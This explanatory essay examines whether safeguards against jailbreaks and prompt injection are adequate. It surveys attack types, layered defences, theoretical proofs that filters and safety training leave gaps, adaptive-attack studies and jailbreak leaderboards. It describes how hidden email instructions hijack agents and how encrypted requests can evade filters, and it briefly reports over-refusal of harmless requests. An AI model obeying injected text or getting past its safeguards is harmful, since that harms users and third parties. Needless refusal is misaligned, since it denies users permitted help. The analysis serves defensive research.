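# Are built-in safeguards against prompt hacking adequate, and should AI developers hunt and patch jailbreaks?

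## Prompt hacking and the safeguards against it

Prompt hacking is the use of crafted text to make a language model do what its developer, or the business running it, meant to prevent. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to respond to the text it receives, called the prompt. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with malware or biological weapons, and put further checks around the models. Deployers, the businesses that build products on a model someone else made, add their own limits. For example, a bank's assistant should discuss a customer's accounts but not reveal information about other customers. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) contrasts prompt hacking's use of text with traditional hacking, which exploits flaws in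 software.

Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, credit the term "prompt hacking" to a text that Schulhoff wrote in 2022. Their competition produced the first large record of the practice, with more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries writing about 600,000 prompts against three models of the time. Each of the ten challenges used a template that contained instructions for a task, such as translation, and a gap for the competitor's text. Competitors had to make the model print a fixed harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers had followed the best practice of the day and thought their templates were robust, but competitors solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days. Nobody solved the last, which allowed only emojis as input.

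Those models are long out of date, but the template still shows the mechanism. The model received the deployer's instructions and the stranger's text as one piece of writing, with little besides the wording to indicate which part had priority.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leaking

*SoK* (Rababah, Wu and colleagues, 2024) and Schulhoff's online guide *Prompt Hacking* both divide prompt hacking into jailbreaking, injection and leaking, which differ in who attacks whom.

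In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something its safeguards are meant to block. The victim is usually someone outside the conversation, such as a company whose network is later hit by malware the model produced.

In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page or an email for a model to read. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* gives the example of a phishing email with a hidden instruction. When the recipient asks an AI agent to sort the unread mail, the agent gives the recipient's data to the sender.

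Prompt leaking means extracting the instructions a deployer has given the model. The victim is the deployer, and the harm depends on what the instructions contain, which may include proprietary information. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its own standing instructions and does not count their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk.

Researchers define prompt injection and jailbreaking differently. *The Prompt Report* (2024) uses "prompt injection" whenever user input overrides a developer's instructions, and "jailbreaking" when there are no such instructions to override. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, follow the security organisation OWASP in treating jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. A success rate for "injection" in one paper may therefore include attacks that another paper calls jailbreaking. For questions of responsibility, it is more useful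 to ask whether the user is the attacker or the victim. A narrower definition of injection, in which the hostile text comes from a source other than the user, separates these cases.

The damage also depends on what the model can access. In *Explained*, a newspaper article of November 2026, Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique. A jailbroken agent with access to customer records can do much more damage than a chatbot that only produces forbidden text.

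### The path of one harmful request

Suppose a man with a grudge against his former employer asks a commercial chatbot for working ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment. The chatbot refuses, so he rewords the request and tries again. The chatbot is a hosted system, meaning the model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. Several safeguards are meant to keep him from getting the code, and their number and order vary between companies.

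*Access controls* apply before he types anything. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 went to the general public with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5, with some of them lifted, went to a small vetted group of network defenders and infrastructure companies. The man gets Fable 5. Access controls take account of who is asking, which the text of a request cannot show. Writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is routine for a hired security tester but a crime for an intruder, and Anthropic says the difference lies in who does the work and under what authorisation. Access controls don't stop a vetted user who turns malicious or someone using a stolen account.

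*Operator instructions* come next if the user is using a deployer's product. They may limit the assistant to tax questions, for example, which rules out ransomware. But they are only text, and the user's own text can override them, as happened with the HackAPrompt templates.

An *input classifier* then screens the request. This is a separate automated system, usually much smaller than the main model, that blocks what it classifies as harmful. It would stop the plain request for ransomware. It has less evidence of harm when he disguises the purpose or splits the job into parts that each look innocent.

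Prompts that pass the classifier reach the model itself, where *refusal training* is the next safeguard. The model is more capable than the small classifier and can weigh the whole conversation. But developers also train it to be helpful, and Kumari describes jailbreaks as exploiting the gap between helpfulness and safety, because safety training may not cover every way of framing a request. The model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so a prompt that fails once may work when repeated.

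An *output classifier* screens the answer. Disguised wording in the question helps the man less here, because recognisable ransomware looks the same however he asked for it. The classifier lets through material that looks harmless by itself, such as a fragment of a larger program, or code that a defender might equally want. Some systems, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, combine both screens. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals while it writes and can stop the answer partway.

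*Later review of accounts* is the last layer, and the only one that covers activity across days and users. Anthropic requires business customers' traffic on its most capable models to be kept for 30 days. According to SecurityBrief Asia, this is meant to help the company detect new jailbreaks and behaviour spread over many requests. The man may already have his code by the time a reviewer notices him, but the reviewer can still close his account and supply examples for the next patch.

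Developers call this arrangement defence in depth. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that no single mechanism is perfect and bases its case on the combination. OpenAI uses the same phrase in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) for its own mix of model training, blocking and monitoring. Luo and Han tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that none was best everywhere, but that well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little harm to ordinary answers. However, their attackers had only one message per attempt. The benefit of stacking also depends on the layers failing on different requests, and an attacker who knows the layers will look for one prompt that passes them all.

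### Measuring success and failure

The usual measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. A safeguard can also err by blocking a harmless request, which is called a false positive.

A hypothetical service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its safeguards block 95 of the harmful requests, so the attack success rate is 5 per cent. They also block 1 per cent of the 99,900 harmless requests, and these 999 false positives make up more than nine in ten of the day's blocks. If the developer tightens the safeguards until they block 99 of the harmful requests, and the false positive rate rises to 3 per cent, the service blocks four more harmful requests a day and nearly 2,000 more harmless ones.

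Suppose each of the 100 attackers now tries ten times against the same safeguards. If every attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Luo and Han list both ways of counting among the definitions in use. Some studies average over all attempts, which here gives 5 per cent, and others count a goal as reached if any of N attempts succeeds, which gives 40 per cent. The result can also depend heavily on which attempts are counted. In the HackAPrompt competition, 7.7 per cent of the prompts that people tried in the practice area worked, compared with 83.2 per cent of those they went on to submit for scoring.

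A yes-or-no count also cannot record partial answers. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) graded the replies of three leading models on four levels over 3,312 test cases and concluded that the plain success rate, 22.6 per cent, understated how much the models revealed.

The rate also doesn't show whether the successes have a common cause. A single technique that gets 80 of the invented service's 100 harmful requests through is a universal jailbreak, meaning it can be reused across most of a domain. A technique that works for only one request is narrow. Studies draw the line between the two in different places. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, sets it at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic gives no number and describes a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.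 A technique that worked on 60 of the 100 requests would fall below FAR.AI's threshold but might well fit Anthropic's description.

A jailbreak's breadth does not by itself determine how dangerous it is. Anthropic rates narrow jailbreaks as typically of low to moderate severity because they give the attacker only limited help, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* holds that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains are still dangerous. The danger depends largely on the capability gain, meaning what the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already provide. A narrow jailbreak that yields a single missing step in making a pathogen is serious even if it unlocks little else, whereas one that yields a freely available scanning script is a nuisance.

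### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A hosted model stays on its servers, and users only send it text and receive text back. The developer can therefore replace a classifier, and the new version applies to every user's next request. TechRadar reported that after security researchers bypassed a protective mode in ChatGPT, OpenAI fixed the problem on its own servers.

Installing the replacement is quick. Crude measures, such as suspending an account or blocking a known phrase, can take only hours, while training and checking a better classifier takes longer. The US government acted on a reported bypass of Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic announced a retrained classifier by 30 June. By the company's own figures, the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary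 countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Hosting also lets a developer loosen a safeguard that blocks too much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that lets many more benign biology questions through.

These safeguards fail for an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that training produced) anyone can download. Of the layers that the man with the grudge had to pass, only refusal training is part of the downloaded model. Someone who runs a copy at home can leave out the classifiers, avoid account review, and train the model further until it stops refusing. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, an opinion post on the forum LessWrong, adds that protections which hold today may be trivial to break in 2035,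 when some capabilities, above all biological ones, will be just as deadly. The post offers no tests of this conjecture. The point about copies needs no test, and it also limits what developers can achieve by patching hosted models, because a patch protects the public only to the extent that an attacker cannot get the same help from a model on his own computer.

### What "adequate" means

The dispute over prompt hacking is about whether the safeguards are adequate, whether developers lower the risk by continuing to hunt for and patch jailbreaks, and whether the developer, the deployer or the user should be responsible for preventing misuse.

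If "adequate" means unbreakable, developers concede that their safeguards fall short. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic doubts that any provider can currently achieve perfect resistance and expects that universal jailbreaks will eventually be found. The company has an interest in that position, since it wrote the statement to contest an order that followed a report of one bypass. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

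The other meaning is that a safeguard costs more to break than the attack is worth to the people likely to try. FAR.AI starts from the premise that every leading model "has a price to break" and tries to estimate that price. It found that $58 was enough to break the weakest of four models. It found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest, and estimated that finding one by its method would probably cost more than $14,000. That sum would deter the man with the grudge, but not a criminal group that expects a large ransom. This is why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, asks that threat models specify the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and which attackers they cover, from novices to organised, persistent groups.

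The price of discovering a jailbreak can also be a misleading measure of protection. Once the finder posts the technique, others can use it for free until the developer patches it. Attackers can also switch to a weaker model, so making one model expensive to break may not make the attack itself expensive. The price needed to deter attackers also depends on the potential harm. A price of $14,000 may be ample for a jailbreak that produces spam but far too low for one that helps someone make a pathogen.

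## What theory says about complete protection and about fixing flaws one at a time

Developers concede that they cannot make a model unbreakable, and theory largely supports them. Researchers have explained why safety training leaves gaps and have proved that some kinds of safeguard must leave them. A safeguard with gaps may still be worth improving. Whether it helps to close the gaps one at a time depends on how many there are and on whether attackers would find the same ones developers do. Security researchers debated this question for ordinary software long before chatbots existed.

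### Two causes of failure

A chatbot picks up most of its abilities in pretraining, by learning to predict text from a vast collection. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses of this process.

One weakness is that the stages of training have competing objectives. Training penalises the model for ignoring a harmless instruction, for writing text unlike its pretraining data, and for helping with harm. These aims usually agree, but a jailbreak makes them conflict by surrounding a harmful request with innocent-looking instructions that are hard to follow while refusing. The model then sometimes helps with the request. The conflict comes from what the training rewards, so a larger model trained in the same way will have it too.

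The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model learns to process forms of writing that are missing from its examples of requests to refuse. When a harmful request arrives in such a form, the model can process it and answers, because its refusal training did not generalise to that form.

Wei and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to design attacks. They tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, with 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, so the developers had already trained against requests like these. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. The three best methods together succeeded on 96 per cent (GPT-4) and 99 per cent (Claude) of 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks. Both models are long obsolete,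 so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. A control experiment is of more lasting interest. When the researchers kept the form of one attack but reversed the instructions that made refusal awkward, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25 per cent to zero. The attack therefore depended on the conflict between objectives, not on odd wording alone.

Training a model against a whole family of attacks can block them without making the model hard to break. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed on it, including one that worked on three quarters of the requests with GPT-4. But other methods still got through on every harmful request. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play form, so the training made it somewhat less useful to ordinary users.

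Making models larger did not help either. GPT-4 understood and answered some disguised requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, could not understand. Wei and colleagues concluded that each new ability gives safety training more to cover, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity. For example, a small classifier has no basis for blocking a disguised request it cannot understand.

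They could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models, so their confirmation is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and says researchers do not understand well enough why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation again, using attacks that combine several techniques.

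### Behaviour that training makes rare

Safety training makes harmful answers less likely. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, this cannot provide complete protection if there is any remaining probability of a harmful answer, however small.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one ill behaved:

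P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the ill-behaved and well-behaved parts, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. Training lowers α. Any model can be split this way mathematically, so the result depends on two further assumptions. The ill-behaved part must stay bad whatever the prompt, and the two parts must remain distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence from the ill-behaved part adds, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence β about which part produced it.

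The argument is then an application of Bayes' rule. A prompt changes the weights of the two parts according to how well each would have predicted it. If the prompt consists of n sentences typical of the ill-behaved part, the odds in favour of that part grow by a factor of about e^(βn). Exponential growth overtakes any fixed α, so some prompt of finite length makes the whole model act almost exactly like its ill-behaved part. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

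(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

where ε is the permitted gap between the model's behaviour score and the worst score that the assumptions guarantee.

The number of sentences an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the weight of the ill-behaved part shrinks. Suppose β is 5 and that weight is one in a million. The odds become even after about three sentences, since ln 1,000,000 is 13.8, and dividing by β gives 2.8. If better training cuts the weight to one in a billion, the attacker needs a little over four. A thousandfold improvement in ordinary use therefore adds less than a sentence and a half to the attack.

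Other safeguards increase the sufficient length but don't remove the problem. If the deployer puts protective instructions before the user's text, the sufficient length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates n answers and shows only the best behaved, it grows by just (ln n)/β, so choosing among a thousand answers again adds less than a sentence and a half in the example. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text it reads and pull it back towards good behaviour, so the attacker must write more in total.

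Wolf and colleagues also ran the process on a real model, Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract its ill-behaved part, so they trained a second copy to behave badly as a stand-in. The chat model began behaving badly after about three sentences, and a standard protective prompt delayed this by about one more sentence. They estimated that β was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the untrained one. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

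The behaviours in these experiments were traits such as disagreeableness, which a model can show in one sentence. The theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes, whereas working ransomware requires a long and correct answer. The theorem also does not apply if α is zero, for instance because the model never learned the dangerous material and cannot produce it. Nor does it cover anything outside the model, so the obvious reply to Wolf and colleagues is to put a filter around it. The prompts in the proof may well be easy for a classifier to recognise, because they work by being much more typical of a badly behaved source than of a well-behaved one.

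### Requests that a weaker filter cannot recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that filters have limits too. In their main theorem, the filter reads each prompt before the model does. Its designers can study the model's answers while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals when it runs. It must let ordinary prompts pass and run much faster than the model. The researchers defend the speed condition by noting that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need aligning, and could replace the model.

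The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These cryptographic puzzles seal a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computing time, which running more machines in parallel cannot shorten. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it six times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Each step needs the previous result, so the solver has to take them in order. But whoever set the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11. Six squarings raise 2 to the power 64, and knowing the factors lets the setter subtract (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 from the exponent and compute 2⁴ = 16 at once. Real puzzles use many more steps and numbers too large for the solver to factorise.

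An attacker encrypts a harmful request and makes the key the solution to such a puzzle, with the number of steps set so that the model has time to solve it and the filter does not. To anyone who has not solved the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random digits to choose among possible next words. The attacker runs that program with the puzzle and encrypted request in place of the random digits, and it produces an ordinary-looking prompt. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one in the time it has, so it can block such prompts only by blocking innocent ones at practically the same rate.

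Further theorems show that even a filter that runs longer than the model fails if the model shares a secret key with the attacker. Output filters can also fail when whether an answer is harmful depends on something the filter cannot compute. Ball and colleagues grant that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

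The main theorem establishes that there are models no fast filter can protect. The argument's weakness is that the model in the proof searches its prompts for hidden puzzles, which no developer would want. Ball and colleagues concede that this model is contrived, but answer that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real losses before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital money) through a flaw once regarded as a theoretical edge case. That is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that commercial models behave like the one in the proof.

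The difference in ability between filter and model does carry over to commercial systems. Wei and colleagues found a natural example in which GPT-4 could read requests that a smaller model could not. Developers who save money by using a very small classifier should expect attackers to look for requests that only the main model understands.

The theorems do not rule out all useful defences. Ball and colleagues' conclusion concerns external filters, so it does not apply to refusal training or to classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals. A filter also has to decide while the user waits, whereas an account reviewer can spend days and far more computing power on a stored conversation. A filter that failed only against prompts built with advanced cryptography would still stop nearly everyone who tried to get past it.

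Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Ball and colleagues estimate how many jailbreaks a real system has or how much work it takes to find one. A developer needs both figures to decide whether to fix the latest reported jailbreak.

### The dispute over finding holes in software

In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether the effort spent on finding and fixing software flaws reduced the harm from break-ins. Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows. If she reports it, the software's maker publishes a fix, which also alerts every attacker, and many users install the fix months late. Call the cost of the resulting break-ins C_pub. If she keeps quiet, perhaps nobody ever finds the flaw and it costs nothing. But with probability p an attacker finds it and exploits it secretly, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices and the public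 phase follows anyway. Reporting therefore lowers the expected cost only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret exploitation would cost $1 million and public exploitation $4 million, p must exceed 80 per cent.

Rescorla thought p was generally low. He assumed that a program contains many flaws and that each remaining one is equally likely to be found next, so an attacker would rarely find the same one as the researcher. If finding and fixing flaws were depleting the supply, new discoveries should become rarer as a program ages. He looked for such a decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no statistically significant trend in any of them. He had only 39 to 111 flaws per system, so he could have missed a moderate decline, and he claimed only that the data did not rule out a constant rate.

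The assumption about equal chances drew objections at once. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a mailing-list thread named after the paper, Simon (2004) replied that, in his long experience, people tend to find the same bugs. Another participant, Damien Miller, suggested that defenders and attackers search in similar ways because they are all human. Rescorla agreed that this was possible and asked for more research.

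In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to count how often separate people had reported the same flaw before the fix came out. Of 182 flaws with a credited reporter, 14 (7.69 per cent) had two or three independent finders. The true rate may well be higher, because Microsoft did not always credit a second reporter and the count stops when the fix appears, often within a few months. It could also be lower, because Microsoft may have merged some different flaws into one. More importantly, all these finders reported to Microsoft. How often attackers find the same flaws as researchers remains unmeasured, and attackers have strong reasons to hide what they find.

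With a p of 7.69 per cent, Rescorla's inequality would justify reporting a flaw only if the secret phase did more than twelve times as much harm as the public one. But p would be higher over a flaw's whole life than in the few months before a fix. Ozment also gave reasons to expect different people to find the same flaws. People use similar search tools, the security-critical part of a program may be small, and when someone discovers a new kind of flaw, others look for more examples of it.

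Better data supported the view that finding and fixing flaws shrinks the pool of those that remain. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter examined seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers search hard for flaws. They separated old code from new, which Rescorla could not do reliably with his database. In the latest version, 61 per cent of the lines predated the study's first version and had not changed since. That first version already contained 62 per cent of the flaws reported during the study, and reports of flaws in the old code became significantly less frequent over time. New and altered code contained up to 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines, or about one in 30,000, a figure that Ozment and Schechter expected to rise as people found more. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the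 work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both grew more secure, although newer code was not necessarily better.

Fewer reports can also mean fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software the number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell with the number of fixes. Even so, the OpenBSD record is good evidence that persistent hunting can reduce the number of flaws in code that changes little for years.

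Rescorla's calculation changes for hosted language models. His public phase causes large losses because users are slow to install fixes, but a developer can patch a hosted model for everyone at once and need not publish the jailbreak. C_pub is then close to zero, and a fix is worthwhile whenever p × C_priv exceeds the cost of the patch, including the cost of blocking more harmless requests. If p is only 5 per cent and the possible loss is $1 million, a developer could justify spending up to $50,000. C_pub rises again if the same jailbreak works on other companies' models or on open-weight copies, because news of it then helps attackers exploit models that don't get the patch.

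### Fifty fixes in a small pool and a large one

Suppose a system's flaws are sparse, with only 100 in total, and the defender fixes 50 of them. If an attacker independently finds one of the original 100 at random, there is a 50 per cent chance that it has already been fixed. If flaws are dense, with 10,000 in total, the same 50 fixes reduce that chance to 0.5 per cent.

The result changes if each fix removes a whole class of related flaws. In the 2004 thread, Ariel Waissbein, whose message Rescorla quoted, said that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and finds conclusive solutions to well-defined problems. The table shows how much this changes the result.

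| Flaws at the start | Each fix removes | Flaws left after 50 fixes | Chance that the attacker's flaw no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 flaw | 50 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 flaw | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| 100 | a class of 10 | 0 (after only 10 fixes) | 100% |
| 10,000 | a class of 10 | 9,500 | 5% |
| 10,000 | a class of 100 | 5,000 | 50% |

With classes of 100, the defender of the large pool does as well as the defender who fixes single flaws in the small one.

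An attacker whose flaw has been patched can search for another. Fixing 50 flaws in the pool of 100 roughly doubles the number he must find before one works, but fixing 50 in the pool of 10,000 raises that number by only half a per cent. Patching therefore makes attacks harder, but only fixing every flaw would stop a patient attacker altogether.

The example also assumes that attackers search at random, a point on which Simon and Miller disagreed with Rescorla. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 flaws are easy to find and account for 80 per cent of what attackers discover. A defender who fixes 50 of these easy flaws blocks 40 per cent of attackers' first finds, compared with 0.5 per cent under random search. So even where flaws are dense, patching can protect well against people who look in the obvious places, though it does much less against a skilled team that goes on to search the other 9,900.

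### Are jailbreaks dense or sparse?

A software flaw usually has a definite place in the code, but a jailbreak is a piece of text, and changing one word can produce another. The number of working prompts is therefore practically endless. It is more useful to count two prompts as the same flaw if the same patch stops both. The number of flaws then depends partly on how good the patches are.

Several features of language models suggest that their pool of flaws is dense. Wei and colleagues found that the strongest attacks combined simple ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. If the competing objectives remain in the training, removing one way of exploiting them leaves others. Developers also replace their models often. OpenBSD became safer while most of its code stayed the same, but a new language model has new abilities, which allow forms of request that no earlier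 patch has covered. Hunting may reduce the flaws in one model shortly before a successor with new flaws replaces it.

Other features make flaws sparser. The classifiers around a commercial system will stop many prompts that get past refusal training, and one improvement to an output classifier can block many jailbreaks at once. Training Claude v1.3 against role play also addressed a whole class of jailbreaks, although it affected harmless requests too. Rapid Response, a patching method, aims to block whole classes by training on many variants of a few observed jailbreaks.

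The density of jailbreaks may also differ by type. Narrow ones could be dense and universal ones sparse, because a universal jailbreak has to work on far more requests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in the two strongest models it tested, which fits this view, though a limited search cannot show that none exist. If this view is right, a developer gains more from removing universal jailbreaks than from trying to fix every narrow one.

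Ozment's reasons for expecting people to find the same flaws apply fairly well to jailbreaks. Many attackers copy techniques from one another or use the same automated tools, and a technique published for one model is soon tried on others. This makes a patch more likely to stop an attack that someone would otherwise have used, however many flaws the model has.

Developers could estimate how many jailbreaks a system has by having two red teams attack it independently and comparing their results. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If each team finds 40 jailbreaks and 20 are the same, the estimate is 40 × 40 / 20, or 80 in all. If only one is the same, the estimate is 1,600. If both teams concentrate on easy jailbreaks, their results will overlap more and the estimate will be too low, so the teams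 should differ in skill and method.

The effort needed to find each new jailbreak would also help show whether the pool is sparse or dense, provided the model stays the same and the developer records the hours and money spent. The twentieth jailbreak should take much more effort to find than the first if the pool is sparse, but about the same effort if it is dense. A count of reports alone would not be enough, because it also falls when hunters lose interest.

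A developer can test whether a patch removes a class of flaws or only one by keeping variants of the reported jailbreak out of the patch's training and counting how many it blocks. The test should also count how many more harmless requests the model refuses. Repeating it on the next model would show whether the protection carries over. The share of the new model's jailbreaks that already worked on the old one would indicate how many of its flaws are inherited, as Ozment and Schechter measured for OpenBSD's old code.

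## How current safeguards perform under test

Published tests of safeguards seem to contradict one another, in large part because the testers attacked different systems, allowed different amounts of effort, and counted different things as a success. In October 2025 researchers got past all 12 of the defences they tried, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against four commercial models and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them and none in the other two. Anthropic has let hundreds of people attack its classifiers for thousands of hours, and very few have found a universal jailbreak.

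### Attacks designed around the defence

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on jailbreaks that others have already published, and report that almost none succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) objected that a real attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. They attacked each of 12 published defences with the method they thought most likely to beat it, allowing plenty of computing power. In each round of their automated attacks, a program wrote a piece of text, tried it on the defended system, and received a score for how close it had come to succeeding, which it used to improve the next attempt.

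| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions telling the model what to trust or refuse | 3 | over 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters that flag suspicious text | 4 | over 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

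One of the trained models, MetaSecAlign, had a reported failure rate of 2 per cent on a standard set of prompt injections, but adaptive attacks raised it to 96 per cent. This fits what Wei and colleagues saw in Claude v1.3, which refused every role-play attack but remained vulnerable to other methods. Keeping a defence's design secret gave only modest protection. The automated search beat MELON, one of the two defences with hidden checks, 76 per cent of the time without access to its design and 95 per cent with full access.

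Human attackers did better than automated ones. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by trying prompt injections on AI agents. Together they beat all 40 challenges, which covered ten models and five of the defences. On a subset where Nasr and colleagues compared the two approaches, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases and the competitors in 100 per cent. The competitors' result is collective, since a challenge counted as beaten if any one of them succeeded.

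Most individual attempts failed, and the model under attack seemed to matter at least as much as the defence. Against the small versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, between 0.2 and 1.4 per cent of submissions worked, with or without a defence. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 per cent worked in one challenge without a defence, and 43.7 per cent worked with a defence called Spotlighting added. Spotlighting may not have caused the increase, because competitors chose how often to submit and may have improved with practice. MELON did rather better against people than the automated results suggest. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate was 11.1 per cent without MELON and 0.4 per cent with it, though on GPT-5 it made no consistent difference.

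Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so these rates can't be used to predict what an agent would do today. But even a very low success rate can be serious for prompt injection, because an attacker can send the same text to many people at almost no cost. If 10,000 agents read a hostile email and 0.2 per cent of them obey it, the attacker has 20 victims.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and deliberately did not measure how much work it took. They also helped the attacker, for example by giving the attacking program each filter's confidence score that a text was hostile, which a commercial service would have no reason to reveal. At least three of the four filters were small classifiers built on an early language model called BERT. Ball and colleagues' theorem concerns filters much weaker than the model they protect, so one would expect filters like these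 to fail. Nasr and colleagues still thought the filters had some use against unsophisticated attackers. The successful texts often looked so ordinary that a filter could have caught them only by blocking many more harmless ones.

The lead researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others worked at a security firm and at HackAPrompt, which runs hacking competitions. Their targets included one Google product, the Model Armor filter, but not the full set of safeguards that OpenAI or Anthropic puts around its flagship models. The results are therefore strong evidence against taking inventors' word for their own defences, but weaker evidence about the best commercial systems.

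### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI tested commercial systems for *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The researchers attacked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 through the interfaces the companies sell to programmers, so any safeguards the companies had put around the models were in place.

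The attacks came from a kit of 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 from techniques they expected to work. The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half were openly malicious. The other half were technical questions with little innocent use, which outside specialists had reviewed.

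Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack started with eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half moved on to all 72 requests in the domain. An attack had to succeed on at least 54 of the 72 to meet FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
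|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

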